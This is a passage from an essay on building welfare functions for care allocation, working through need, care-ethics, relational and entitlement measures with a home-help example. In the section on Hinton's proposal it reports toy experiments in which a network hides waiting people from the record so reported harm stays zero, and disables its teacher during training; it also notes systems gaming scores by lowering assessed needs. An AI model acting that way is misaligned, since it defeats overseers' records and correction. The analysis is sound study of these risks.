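| Total need shortfall, in hours | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Platonic: distance from needs fully met | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
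| Aristotelian: distance from needs equally met | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Miller: differences between shortfalls | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Springhorn: average score, without the minus sign | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

All five give the same order, so the choice between them would not change what the system does here. They give different orders in other cases. If the system starts from C and takes two hours each from Ben and Cleo without giving them to anyone, everyone is two hours short and Ben has no help, yet Miller's total falls from 4 to 0, which is a perfect score. Miller noticed this problem himself, and it makes his formula dangerous to maximise.

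Springhorn's measure has a similar fault when a designer sums it across people, a step he admits is unfinished. Suppose only five hours are available, one for Ana and two each for Ben and Cleo, and a neighbour offers an hour that only Cleo can use. Cleo's score improves from −0.21 to −0.09, but Ana's worsens from −1.39 to −1.73 because the people around her now have more. The total drops from −1.59 to −1.82, so a system maximising it would refuse the neighbour's offer. Springhorn's point about avoidability is useful for judging a society or auditing an agency, but less useful for a system choosing from a fixed set of options, since the two hours that nobody can supply are missing from every option.

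All these formulas take needs as given. Springhorn assumes that a society has already agreed on them. A designer has to make sure that the system cannot alter them, because the easiest way to reduce a shortfall is to lower the assessed need. If the system could reassess Ana at 6 hours, the total in C would fall to zero without anybody getting more help.

Designers who fit the formula to public opinion may also get results they don't want. In the vignette experiment in *Needs as Reference Points*, people rated how just a situation was when only the state could meet someone's need for housing. Their ratings rose slowly far below the level required for a decent life and steeply close to it, so small gains for the worst-off hardly counted. Squaring the share of need met gives a similar curve, on which Ana's first two hours are worth 1/16 and her last two 7/16. A priority rule would give more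 weight to the first two. Bauer and Siebel (2024), in *Measuring Need-Based Justice*, found that people also give a need less weight when the person is responsible for having it, and rate the need to take part in social life below the need to survive.

A designer could separate C from D by counting company from someone familiar as another of Ana's needs, with its own threshold, so that D would have a shortfall that C lacks. If the weight on this need came from surveys, it would probably be low, because researchers summarising their own studies on The Experimental Philosophy Blog report that people rank kinds of need in the order survival, decency, belonging, autonomy. This approach also treats the relationship as a good that someone delivers to Ana, and the formula still omits what the carer gains or loses from it.

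### Weighting people by who cares about them

Relationships can enter the function as weights instead. Let w(i,j) be how much person i values one unit of well-being for person j, with w(i,i) = 1. Everything i cares about is then

Vᵢ = w(i,1)u₁ + w(i,2)u₂ + … + w(i,n)uₙ

If a system works for Ana's daughter alone, this is the weighted sum from the previous section, and a fair sketch of partiality.

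The trouble starts when a system serves everyone and adds these values up. Collecting the terms for each person gives

V₁ + … + Vₙ = W₁u₁ + … + Wₙuₙ, where Wⱼ = w(1,j) + w(2,j) + … + w(n,j)

The weight on j's well-being is the sum of everybody's care for j, including j's own. Suppose people give themselves a weight of 1 and give 0.5 to each other person they care about. Someone whom two others care about then has a weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, while someone with no friends or family has a weight of 1. The system therefore values a unit of well-being for the isolated person half as much as a unit for the other person.

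In the hours example, once Ana's weight passes 2, the best division becomes 8 hours for her, 2 for Ben and 2 for Cleo. Three devoted children among the people the system serves are enough to raise Ana's weight to 2.5. Cleo then loses half her help solely because nobody loves her, though her needs have not changed.

Computer scientists have studied the same sum for other purposes. *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier) models group decisions in which each person gets utility from their own preferences and from the satisfaction of people they are connected to. *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Larson, 2019) generalises the result above, showing that maximising welfare in such a group amounts to a weighted vote over what each person wants for themselves, with weights that depend on the shape of the network. This weighting seems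 harmless, even considerate, when a group of friends is picking a restaurant.

*Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* also covers a global model, in which one person responds to another's total satisfaction, including what that person feels about others. Suppose Ana's daughter cares about Ana, and Ana cares about Cleo, each at 0.5. Cleo's weight is 1.5 if only direct care counts, but 1.75 in the global model, because the daughter wants Ana to be happy and Ana is happier when Cleo is. Well-connected people therefore gain even more weight. Two people who care only about each other get a weight of 2 each instead of 1.5. For three friends who all care about one another at 0.5, the weights grow without limit, so a designer would have to cap how much each person can care in total.

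Capping each person's total concern looks fair, but it hurts a different group, those who care for others and get no care in return. Suppose everyone has one unit of concern to share out. If Ana keeps two thirds for herself and gives one third to Cleo, who cares only about herself, and nobody else cares about Ana, then Ana's weight is 2/3 and Cleo's is 4/3. Ana counts for less than she would if she were selfish, which a care ethicist could hardly accept.

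We also need a way to determine w(i,j). *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) infers such links among experts who have to agree in an emergency, and counts one expert as having empathy for another if the other's preferences influence them. But influence is a poor guide to care, because a bullied wife may take her husband's preferences into account at every step, and this test would count that as empathy for him.

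One response is to exclude people's concern for others before adding up well-being, so that each person's well-being counts once and the weights return to 1. This removes most of the problem, but care also affects carers. If two daughters sleep better when Ana has enough help, their own well-being rises, and the utilitarian sum rightly includes it. Helping an isolated person has no such side benefits, so a gap remains. Its size depends on how much better the daughters sleep, which is at least a factual question.

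Care ethicists have a more basic reply, that adding up private affections misreads their view. A daughter's duty to her mother is agent-relative, meaning that it gives the daughter, but not the agency, a reason to put Ana first. Tronto argues that care is a public responsibility, and that a democracy has to decide openly who provides it and who gets it. If care is left to affection, people without family go short, and those with money or status can avoid the work. The philosopher Eva Kittay starts from the fact that everyone is dependent at some point in life. Someone who looks after a dependant has less time and energy for her own needs, and so comes to depend on others herself. Kittay holds that society owes support to carers as well as to the people they look after.

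Tronto's reply can be read as the public caring about everybody by the same amount p, which adds p to each person's weight. With p = 1, the person whom two people love has a weight of 3 and the isolated person has a weight of 2. The relative gap narrows, but it becomes negligible only if p is very large. Public care that tops everyone up to the same level works better: the isolated person gets an extra 1, and both weights are 2. But then everyone's weight is equal, so the welfare function is anonymous again and relationships no longer affect the ranking.

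A more promising reading uses relationships as evidence about unmet need. If Ana's daughter is willing to provide two hours, the system needs to find only six for Ana, the total need falls from 14 to 12, and there is enough for everyone. This reading also favours Cleo, who has no family and so keeps her full claim on public help. It seems much closer to what Tronto has in mind.

Kittay's reply shows what can go wrong with it. The daughter's two hours raise Ana's well-being from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Suppose the daughter needs four free hours a week to rest and has exactly four. Giving up two lowers the share of her own need that is met by 0.5, twice her mother's gain. If the function covers only the three clients, it counts Ana's gain but not the daughter's loss. The designer has to include the daughter, and so has to decide whose well-being counts before choosing any weights.

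Another option is to keep the weights personal, with one system working for each family and none for the public. This respects the agent-relative character of care but doesn't protect Cleo. If the families' systems all compete for the same 12 hours, Ana has several working for her and Cleo has only her own. An isolated person like Cleo would still go short, because of bargaining rather than adding up the weights.

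### Relationship terms on a graph

Weights that stay fixed across the options also cannot separate C from D, as the previous section showed. To do that, the function needs a term for the relationship itself. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, write one down. They represent a moral situation as a graph, where each node is someone or something that matters morally and each edge joins two nodes when one's state can directly affect the other's. Welfare at a given moment is

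U(s) = Σ ψᵥ(sᵥ) + Σ ψᵤᵥ(sᵤ, sᵥ)

The first sum runs over all nodes, and ψᵥ scores the state of one person. The second runs over all edges, and the relationship term ψᵤᵥ scores the states of two people together. Without the second sum, this would be an ordinary utilitarian function.

In the hours example, each client's term is the share of their need that is met. Each tie between a client and their regular carer scores 0.2 if that carer keeps coming and 0 if not. All three clients keep their regular carers in A, B, C and E, and none does in D. This calculation leaves out the carers' own levels for now.

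| Option | Person terms | Relationship terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 | 0.6 | 2.35 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| C | 2.75 | 0.6 | 3.35 |
| D | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| E | 2.75 | 0.6 | 3.35 |

C and E score highest, and D scores below B even though D meets more needs. C and E still tie because neither sum includes Ben's consent.

D's rank depends on the choice of 0.2 as the score for each tie. If each tie scores λ instead, B has 2.5 + 3λ and D has 2.75, so D overtakes B once λ falls below 1/12. A has 1.75 + 3λ and overtakes D once λ rises above 1/3. The system would then rank leaving Ana with a quarter of the help she needs above D, provided that she knows the person who brings it. Most people would want λ between 1/12 and 1/3, which is a wide range.

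Kanwal and colleagues go on to give a formula for each of several ethical theories, including duty-based ethics, contractualism and virtue ethics. Their version for care ethics uses only relationship terms:

T = Σₜ γᵗ Σ ψᵤᵥ(sᵤ(t), sᵥ(t))

Here t is the time step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The inner sum covers only the ties in a neighbourhood around one focal agent, such as everyone within two links. They describe these mappings as deliberately schematic and call the theories "caricatured". It would therefore be unfair to treat the formula as their considered view of care ethics, but the effects of using it are still worth examining.

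Without the person terms, A, B, C and E all score 0.6 and D scores 0, so the system would not prefer C, where Ana gets 6 hours, to A, where she gets 2. A designer can fix this by making each relationship term depend on how well the carer meets the need. For example, a tie could score the client's share of need met if the regular carer comes. The scores are then 1.75 for A, 2.5 for B, 2.75 for C and E, and still 0 for D. This fits Tronto's idea that competence is part of care, but it scores D too low, because Ana does get her meals and bath there.

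With the neighbourhood, an isolated person counts for less than they did under the summed weights, which gave Cleo a weight of 1. In the care formula, someone with no ties to the focal agent or to anyone near them adds nothing to the score, whatever happens to them. If the focal agent is Ana's carer and the neighbourhood extends one link, Ben and Cleo are both outside it. To include everyone who needs help, a public agency would have to count itself as linked to all of them, which is roughly Tronto's view expressed as a graph.

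Kanwal and colleagues justify the restriction mainly by limits on computing power, not by partiality. Tracing consequences takes computation, so an agent with limited computing power can consider many people briefly or a few people in depth. In their model, ethical theories are different ways of allocating that computing power, while the underlying measure of welfare stays the same. Care ethics is then an efficient strategy where a few people depend heavily on each other. On this account, an agent with unlimited computing power would maximise U over the whole graph instead of the neighbourhood. Held would presumably reject that, since the daughter's reason to put her mother first doesn't depend on how much computing power she has. Someone who agrees with Held can still use the model, since attention is limited, but it only explains why care is useful and doesn't address its moral claim.

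What the model adds for a designer is the effect of looking ahead. Its main example is an invented social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them, where welfare falls with each person's polarisation and with disagreement across each tie. Over two steps, punishing the connector along with the extremists scores −0.088, better than the −0.297 for punishing the extremists alone. In the long run it scores −0.955 against −0.634, because resentment spreads slowly through the connector's ties. (The figures depend on parameters that the researchers picked.)

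Ties in home help often work in the same direction, but their benefit comes late. Suppose a rota of strangers can give Ana one extra hour of help a week, worth 0.125. A regular carer cannot give that hour, but the tie between her and Ana is worth nothing in the first week, then 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and 0.2 a week from the fifth week on. After six weeks the extra hours have added 0.75 and the tie would have added 0.70. After seven weeks the tie is ahead, at 0.90 against 0.875. A system that plans only six weeks ahead chooses the rota every time, so it never observes the tie's later benefit.

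Another drawback of grouping several people into one node is that a planner in the model then has to treat them all alike. Scheduling software that stores carers as interchangeable staff does this, so it cannot distinguish plan C from plan D.

### Who sets the numbers

The same 0.2 is worth 1 hour 36 minutes of extra help to Ana, 48 minutes to Cleo and 24 minutes to Ben. A designer could instead ask each client how much help they would give up to keep their carer. If Ana says an hour, Cleo a quarter of an hour and Ben nothing, their ties score 0.125, 0.0625 and 0. The total is 0.1875, less than the 0.25 required for B to stay ahead of D, so by the clients' own figures the rota with more help (D) beats equal shares with familiar carers (B).

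Asking the clients is better than guessing, but a dependent person's answer can be unreliable. Someone who fears her carer, or who has nobody else to talk to, may say she would give up almost anything to keep that carer.

Developers often ask outsiders instead. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares training on human feedback to care by focus group, since the system learns to give whatever answer the hired raters would approve of most. He thinks it is not obvious how much say states, companies, raters and users should each have. In home help, the raters would not live with the result, and the survey evidence on belonging suggests they might give ties low scores. The client could reasonably have the first say about her own ties, with the public setting an upper limit because every tie the agency protects uses hours that someone else could have had.

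The function should also count the carer's well-being, because she is part of the relationship too. She is a node in the graph, so the designer can give her a person term like anyone else. If keeping Ana's carer means a long journey that lowers the carer's own well-being by 0.3, that loss outweighs the 0.2 from the tie, and the system should look for another arrangement. Without her term, the system will ignore such losses and wear her out. Care agencies already have a reputation for relying on their staff's goodwill, and software that leaves out the carer's well-being would do the same.

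### Ties that should not score

A fair objection is that any such score rewards bad relationships along with good ones. Suppose Ana's regular carer bullies her, which lowers her well-being by 0.15. With the bully, Ana's well-being and the value of the tie add up to 0.75 − 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.80. With a stranger who treats her well, the total is 0.75. The system therefore keeps the bully, as it would for any harm smaller than 0.2.

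Making the relationship term depend on how both people are doing helps somewhat. If the tie scores 0.2 times the well-being of whichever person is worse off, then with the bullied Ana at 0.60 it scores 0.12, and the total of 0.72 is below the stranger's 0.75. This version also gives a lower score to a tie in which the client does well by exhausting the carer. But the system still tolerates any harm to Ana smaller than 0.125, the amount she would lose from one less hour of help. Changing the weight cannot eliminate this tolerance as long as the tie has a positive score. A constraint that ends the arrangement when there is abuse would eliminate it, and seems better here, since few people think familiarity makes some cruelty acceptable.

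A system that learns to raise its score may also do so in ways that have nothing to do with care. Christian reports that the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found that she was making the boy drink water to earn more. An agency that scores visits can create needs in the same way, and one that scores lasting ties can make it hard to change carers or quietly discourage Ana from making friends elsewhere. Christian observes that parents use incentives as a short-term tactic to serve broader aims, not as the foundation of care. Kanwal and colleagues similarly warn against reducing moral competence to a single score.

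These safeguards all depend on someone finding out that the tie has become harmful. A record of who visited whom looks the same whether the carer is kind or cruel, and the client may be too frightened or too ill to complain. Tronto's responsiveness is meant to detect this, but it concerns how the care goes from visit to visit, which neither needs nor ties record.

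## Care as a process and as a disposition

Care ethicists would say that better records of hours and visits cannot fully solve this problem. They see care as something people do, and the person receiving it has a say in whether they did it well. A welfare function that scores only how everybody ends up omits the act of caring. DemNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens* explains that Tronto treats care as a practice rather than a feeling, with distinct phases that can each go wrong in their own way. This helps a designer because an agency can observe a practice more easily than a feeling.

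### Putting a clock on care

Suppose the agency has adopted plan C, and Ana's arthritis gets worse and she can no longer cook safely. Six days pass before a carer writes this down. A day later a coordinator takes responsibility for the problem, and four days after that a carer starts coming at lunchtime, using an hour previously spent on cleaning. Three days later, someone asks Ana how it is going. She says lunch comes too early, and two days later the agency moves the visit.

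All this took 16 days. Ana received six hours of help every week, so the utilitarian sum stayed at 2.75 throughout, as it would have if nobody had acted. But the 16 days can be divided into the four phases of care that Tronto first described: 6 days for attentiveness, 1 for responsibility, 4 for competence and 5 for responsiveness. Attentiveness took the longest, so an agency that wants to be quicker should start with how its carers notice needs. Tronto's later work adds a fifth phase, solidarity or "caring with", which concerns how a community shares the giving and receiving of care.

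| Phase | How it fails in the hours example | What the agency could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Nobody notices that Ana has stopped cooking | Days from a change in need to a record of it |
| Responsibility | Each carer assumes that another one will report it | Share of recorded needs with a named person and a date |
| Competence | The carer comes, but after Ana has given up on lunch | Share of visits that happen on time with the tasks done |
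| Responsiveness | Nobody asks Ana whether the new visit helps | Days from a complaint to a changed schedule, and whether the client says the change worked |
| Solidarity | Cleo waits longest because no relative rings up for her | Gap in waiting times between clients with and without family |

A designer who adds these measures together can get a bad result. Say each measure runs from 0 to 1, and one agency scores 0.95 on everything except responsiveness, where it scores 0.15. Its average is 0.79. Another agency scores 0.75 on all five, so the average ranks it lower, even though the first agency hardly ever acts on a complaint. Minimum levels avoid this:

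maximise W(u(x)) over all x in S with m₁(x) ≥ t₁, …, m₅(x) ≥ t₅

Here mₖ is the measure for phase k and tₖ is the lowest acceptable level. If every tₖ is 0.7, only the second agency passes. The measures are now constraints, and calculating them requires a record of events as well as results.

Speed is also a crude measure of good care. An agency that rewrites the rota an hour after every complaint may keep reassigning carers before anyone has found out what went wrong.

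### The 6-Pack of Care

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, have built a design method for AI systems called the 6-Pack of Care. Five of its six parts follow Tronto's phases, and the sixth, symbiosis, keeps each system local and temporary. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the method as a complement to existing alignment methods, which the institute still considers indispensable. The project's website, Civic AI, gives procedures and one headline measure for each part.

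| Part | Procedure | Headline measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Collect local accounts, and use software to find proposals that opposing groups both support | Which affected groups the record still misses or under-represents |
| Responsibility | Contracts with deadlines and money held in escrow | Share of obligations that have an owner and proper authority, and that the owner keeps on the published terms |
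| Competence | Transparency, fast feedback and automatic "circuit breakers" | Share of audited decisions that pass the checks, leave a usable trace and stay within limits |
| Responsiveness | Tests written by the community, and a public explanation when someone challenges a result | Whether people trust the system more after a bad outcome and an attempted repair |
| Solidarity | Data that people can take elsewhere, and shared safety work | Whether different groups take part in decisions and endorse them together |
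| Symbiosis | A bounded purpose and a planned end | Whether the system could hand over or shut down on schedule without loss of rights or service |

Each headline measure has supporting figures. For responsiveness, these include the time taken to close an appeal, the share of repairs completed and whether a harm recurs within 90 days. They are close to what the clock recorded for Ana. The headline measure for responsiveness is more demanding, because trust has to end up higher than it was before the failure. It can also be applied only after a failure, so an agency that rarely lets anyone down will have little to report.

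The method grew out of a deliberation in Taiwan about online scam advertisements that impersonated real people. Civic AI reports that 447 citizens, selected to represent the population, worked out what to do. According to Tang (2026), 85 percent of them endorsed the core package, the others said they could live with it, and such ads fell by 94 percent within a year. Tang credits the fall to giving people a voice. That may be right, but Taiwan also passed a joint-liability law on these ads, which might have worked without an assembly. Civic AI itself cites a Reuters investigation reporting that Meta rerouted the ads to nearby places without such a law. The project's other examples include a ten-week deliberation in California, where more than 1,400 state employees produced over 2,600 ideas on government efficiency. These examples are decent evidence that large groups can deliberate online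 and sometimes change policy. They are not yet evidence about the headline measures, because none of the results is a measurement of them.

Tang rejects maximising any single number, which Tang calls utilitarian logic, and wants systems that are good enough for particular communities. Civic AI's stock example is a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer, which could succeed while wrecking much that the goal leaves out. *plurality and 6pack care*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead recommends several limited systems, such as one that simulates how proteins fold and one that helps laboratories share what they know. Each system's scope and budget would be capped. The project calls such systems *kami*, after the Shinto spirits of particular places.

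Civic AI's measures have thresholds, and a community that has reached its threshold should stop trying to raise its score. This solves the problem with averages, but the system still needs a ranking. Suppose an assembly decides that every client must get at least half the help they need, from someone they know. A fails because Ana gets only 0.25 of the help she needs, and D fails because the helpers are strangers. B, C and E all meet the assembly's requirement, so the system needs some other basis for choosing among them. Civic AI describes a slow lane, where citizens set rights and red lines, and a fast lane, where a system acts within them at machine speed. In terms of the optimisation problem, citizens settle S in the slow lane, but the system still needs some W to act in the fast lane.

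Thresholds also cause problems. Once Ana has half her hours, the threshold gives the system no reason to find her more. A district that has never had decent home help may set the threshold low because its people have learned to expect little.

### Obligations that nobody chose

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue that preference optimisation cannot represent relational ethics at all, because "relational obligations are not preferences". A preference is what a user would choose if asked, whereas an obligation can arise from how a company designs a system, without anyone choosing it. They add that raters compare individual outputs, but attachment and dependence build up over months, so no single comparison can show them. They also doubt that a person can serve as a fixed standard for the machine, since long use changes the person.

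Their main example is Replika, a companion app with more than 25 million users. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, its owner, Luka, removed the romantic and sexual features without warning. Users described something like bereavement. The share of posts related to mental health on the app's Reddit forum rose fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.65 percent, though this covers only people attached enough to the app to post there.

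Pasandi and Pasandi propose sorting AI systems into four tiers by the relationship they create. A tool such as a search engine needs only ordinary product safety. Users should be told when a system adapts to them. Where memory and emotional mirroring create an affective bond, the designers are responsible for the consequences and should watch for dependence. Companions designed for deep bonds also need clinical oversight and a transition plan before any change of personality. Developers would do a relational impact assessment before release, much as builders assess effects on the environment. In a sample assessment, Replika is placed in the top tier, so its developer, Luka, would have had to give notice of a change to its personality, explain the change and offer users support. Pasandi and Pasandi admit that no validated instruments exist for assigning the tiers, and that the line between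 an adaptive tool and an affective bond is blurry.

A reward over whole interaction histories would answer part of this critique. Let r₁, …, r_T be the ratings of T conversations, and let D(h) be the harm that shows up only in the whole history h:

G(h) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T − D(h)

If one chatbot earns 0.8 in each of 100 conversations and another earns 0.7, the first wins by 80 to 70 when the separate ratings are added up. But if the first leaves its user so dependent that D is 15, subtracting D brings its total down to 65, and it loses. The problem with rating single outputs therefore comes from what raters see, and a designer can show them the whole history instead. However, 100 conversations then yield only one judgement, and it arrives months late.

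The point about changing people is harder to answer. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may rate those six months as the best of their life. A designer could ask the person's friends, or ask the person again a year after they stopped using it, but any choice of judge depends on a view about which version of the person counts, and no formula for G settles that.

On obligations and preferences, "cannot represent" seems too strong. A developer can ask raters whether a system kept its obligations instead of which output they like, and can penalize or forbid breaches. The obligations then have to come from somewhere other than the users' preferences, which is presumably what Pasandi and Pasandi want. But in the Replika case, Luka made the change, and no reward given to the chatbot could have made the company warn its customers. Some relational duties belong to the people who run a system,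 and a welfare function inside the machine is the wrong place for them. A home-help agency would be in the same position as Luka if it replaced its scheduling software and this changed everyone's regular carer.

### Hinton's maternal machine

While the approaches so far put care into procedures around the system, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants it in the system's own motives. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that Hinton has argued since August 2025 that AI should have something like "maternal instincts", because a mother is a more capable being who puts a less capable one first. He said, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." He holds that care can be separated from capability, and that a caring system able to switch off its care would not want to. In November 2025, he answered "Not really" when asked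 whether work on this had begun.

Balogh builds a small version with the roles rearranged. A "mother" network trains a "child" network to care about third parties and is then removed. The setting is a toy world where a few people get thirsty and ask for water. The child network has two steps to serve each request. It can bring water, replace poisoned water, or work on its own task for a reward. It is graded 0 for giving someone poisoned water, 0.2 for missing the deadline, which counts as a lapse, and 1 for anything harmless.

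The network learns its care measure separately from its own reward. The measure g(s, a) gives each action a in situation s a value between 0 and 1, based on the least harm the network can still guarantee after taking it:

g(s, a) = 1 − C(s, a)

C is that guaranteed harm level, and when an action affects several people, the lowest value among them counts. At each step the network may take only actions with g of at least ½. If there are none, it must take one with the highest g. It then chooses among the permitted actions according to its own reward. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Carrying on with the task harms nobody immediately but leaves only harmful options at the next step, so its value is 0.2. Replacing the water has a value of 1 and is the only permitted action.

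A designer might try to add a term for care to the reward. Balogh first proves, in one line, that a learner whose objective and inputs omit what happens to the recipient will learn the same behaviour whatever counts as harm. The labels that mark an outcome as harmful affect neither the learner's reward nor the way its world changes, so changing them does not affect its training. When Balogh inverted every label, the policy stayed bit-for-bit identical. The theorem implies that someone has to supply a signal that depends on the recipient. It does not show that richer training could never produce care, or that what a language model has read about care has no effect on it.

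A penalty supplies one, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Serving a request earns 3 points of thanks, so if the penalty for a lapse is c points, the network scores higher by lapsing once its own task earns more than 3 + c. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 1,003. The same weakness let Ana's agency keep a bullying carer for the sake of familiarity. It matters less when rewards have limits, because a penalty larger than the whole range of possible rewards works as well as a ban. In the hours example, the utilitarian sum always lies between 0 and 3, so a penalty of more than 3 would be enough.

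The experiments succeeded within the world they were built for. In one test, which Balogh preregistered, the child network trained with two people, lost its teacher, and moved to a world with four people while the reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60. It never permitted a wrong action in any of the five runs, and harm stayed at the unavoidable level of 0.0118 per step. A second experiment added a speech task and let the network's internal representation keep changing. The protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without using the harmful word, and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes overall. The protection reduced their own reward, which averaged 22.73, compared with 68.67 for an unrestricted network.

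Another registered test failed. Balogh concedes that two of its criteria were badly posed, one of them because meeting it required less harm than was achievable. Even when Balogh counted only avoidable harm, one run in five kept causing it, at 0.199 per step. The measure covered only the immediate effect of each action, so the network could carry on with its task beside the poisoned water.

In a further trial, the network could hide a waiting person from the record. A version that learned care from reports hid people almost constantly, causing real harm of 0.264 per step while reported harm stayed at zero. A version that learned from the recipient's actual state kept harm to the unavoidable level. For Tronto's responsiveness, this means that Ana's own account matters, but somebody also has to check on her directly, particularly if the system controls how her complaints reach the office.

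Balogh's guarantees do not cover home help, where Ana, Ben and Cleo all need help in the same week and there are only 12 hours. The guarantees hold for new people in familiar roles, and Balogh checked them with up to 128 people. They fail when two people ask at once or when the water can run out, because the learned table of values then permits some unsafe actions. To cover home help, the designer would have to describe the roles again and certify a new table.

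Even a correct table would secure only a minimum. If the share of need met stands in for Balogh's grades, only A leaves anyone below ½, so the rule excludes A and permits the rest. A system rewarded for the agency's profit then picks D, the rota of strangers, if that is the cheapest option.

The work also does not settle Hinton's claim that a caring machine would choose to stay caring. Balogh has no general result on this and instead protects the mechanism from change. When the child network could disable its teacher during training, it did so if the thanks for helping were worth less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task.

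### What carers do that alignment methods leave out

Christian finds some of what Hinton wants in inverse reinforcement learning, a method AI researchers already use, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour and adopts them. The stronger party usually makes the weaker one serve its purposes. A carer instead serves the weaker party's purposes, and so does a machine that sees someone reach for a cup and hands it to them, as children do at eighteen months.

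But the method learns mainly from what people can show, and someone who cannot get out of bed cannot easily show that they want to walk in the garden. Carers also give help that nobody asked for. Christian thinks they must accept people as they are and help them to look after one another and, where possible, to stop needing care, and that inferring goals covers neither of these duties. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", which he takes as a warning, the Machine meets every bodily want and people lose the ability to support each other or live without it.

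This complicates the need shortfall. Suppose a carer spends some of Ana's hours on exercises until she can dress herself, and her need falls from 8 hours to 7. Her six hours of care now meet 86 percent of her need instead of 75. An assessor could produce the same improvement just by recording her need as 7 hours. A rule that fixes Ana's need at 8 hours would prevent this cheating but would also hide her recovery. The agency needs separate evidence that her need has fallen, such as whether she is dressing herself.

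### Paternalism

An obvious objection to talk of mothers is that adults don't want to be mothered. Suppose Ana wants to cancel her evening visit and manage the stairs by herself. Cancelling would lower her score on the hours measure from 0.75 to 0.625, so a system that maximises the measure would try to keep the visit.

Christian replies that giving people whatever they ask for can also be a failure of care. A machine that infers goals from behaviour would help a compulsive gambler to gamble. He suggests four possible grounds for refusing a request. It may conflict with the carer's own aims or with the person's higher goals. The person's future self may be grateful for the refusal. Finally, what they want may be bad for them, since the brain has separate systems for wanting something and liking it.

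These grounds are much stronger for a toddler with a fork near a socket than for Ana. Parents can expect a child to grow up and see the point, but Ana already has an adult's judgement. Her future gratitude is also weak evidence if the system has spent a year shaping what she thinks. Conflict with her own goals is a better ground, if they really are hers. If she has told the agency that her main goal is to stay out of hospital, a carer can fairly remind her of it when she cancels. The carer's own aims may justify refusing a request that would harm somebody else, but that is not paternalism.

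Balogh's design avoids part of the charge, because the veto restricts what the machine does without giving it power over what people do, and because care starts with a request. But people in the toy world cannot withdraw a request, so a network that stopped helping someone who had changed their mind would be marked down for a lapse. A designer could fix this by adding refusal to the list of events and giving it a grade of 1.

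Civic AI replies that people should have a say in decisions because those decisions affect their lives, even if a benevolent machine would decide better without them. The project also considers a system to have failed if people have come to depend on it, so it measures readiness to shut down. It wants machines to handle information and logistics so that neighbours can provide personal support. This division of labour is attractive, but if participation counts for its own sake, the function is no longer welfarist. If its score is also continuous, Kaplow and Shavell's theorem implies that it will sometimes favour asking people even when everyone would be better off if the machine did not ask.

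Asking Ana takes little effort. If she understands the risk and still says no, the agency can record the evening need as closed, so the system doesn't count her choice as a shortfall. Some people refuse help because they are depressed or afraid of the carer, so after a refusal someone other than that carer should also visit and ask why.

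## Scoring respect for property and consent

Ana can refuse an evening visit because it concerns her own body and her own home. Libertarians give people a similar authority over what they own, so on their view Ben decides what happens to the six hours he paid for and doesn't need, however much good those hours would do for Ana and Cleo. Many libertarians would express this as a constraint, which only permits or forbids an action. A designer may also want to know whether taking four hours from Ben is less bad than taking six. Economists can put a number on this either by measuring how far people end up from what they are entitled to or by giving more weight to people from whom the government has already taken more.

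### Distance from entitlement

If person i is entitled to tᵢ hours and receives hᵢ, the entitlement shortfall is

kᵢ = max(tᵢ − hᵢ, 0)

This score works like the need shortfall, but with entitlement in place of need. Suppose for now that people are entitled to what they paid for, which is 2 hours for Ana, 8 for Ben and 2 for Cleo. Option A gives them exactly that, so its total shortfall is 0. B leaves Ben 4 hours short, and C and D leave him 6 hours short. A designer who minimises the total therefore picks A, even though it leaves the most need unmet.

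The distance from a required distribution was 8 for B and 12 for C, twice the shortfall in each case, because it counted each hour once when Ben lost it and again when someone else received it. The two measures rank options identically as long as the total number of hours is fixed. But if a charity pays for four extra hours for Ana, the distance from the original contracts rises by 4, as if the charity had wronged somebody, while the shortfall stays the same.

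Neither measure records why Ben is short of hours of care. His shortfall is the same whether snow keeps his carer at home for six hours or the system reassigns those hours. A libertarian would say that Ben is owed at most a refund for the snow, but that the system has taken something that belongs to him. A designer who agrees has to count only the hours that a person or the system takes away.

### What people consider a fair share

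Any distance has to be measured from a target, and people disagree about the target. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on how common each view is. Students at a Norwegian business school each chose how much of an initial credit to invest, and chance decided whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. The experimenters then put the students in pairs, and each student proposed a division of the money the pair had produced.

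Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and the other invests 100 at the low rate. They produce 800 and 200, so they have 1,000 to divide. A strict egalitarian gives each of them 500. A libertarian gives each what he or she produced. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, so divides the money in proportion to the investments, which gives 667 and 333.

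Few people are fair at any price, so the model also has to allow for greed. It assumes that a student chooses the amount y that maximises

V(y) = γy − β(y − m)² ÷ 2X

Here m is the amount the student considers fair, X is the total, and γ and β are the weights on money and fairness. The best choice is y = m + γX/β, the fair amount plus a share of the total that grows with the weight on money relative to fairness. From the students' proposals, Cappelen and colleagues estimated that a little over two fifths of the students were strict egalitarians, slightly fewer were liberal egalitarians, and less than a fifth were libertarians.

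The same three views give different scores in the hours example. To apply the liberal egalitarian view, suppose a day's work earns Ben two hours of help but earns Ana or Cleo one. Ben then worked four days for his eight hours, and the other two worked two days each. Dividing the 12 hours in proportion to days worked gives 3 to Ana, 6 to Ben and 3 to Cleo.

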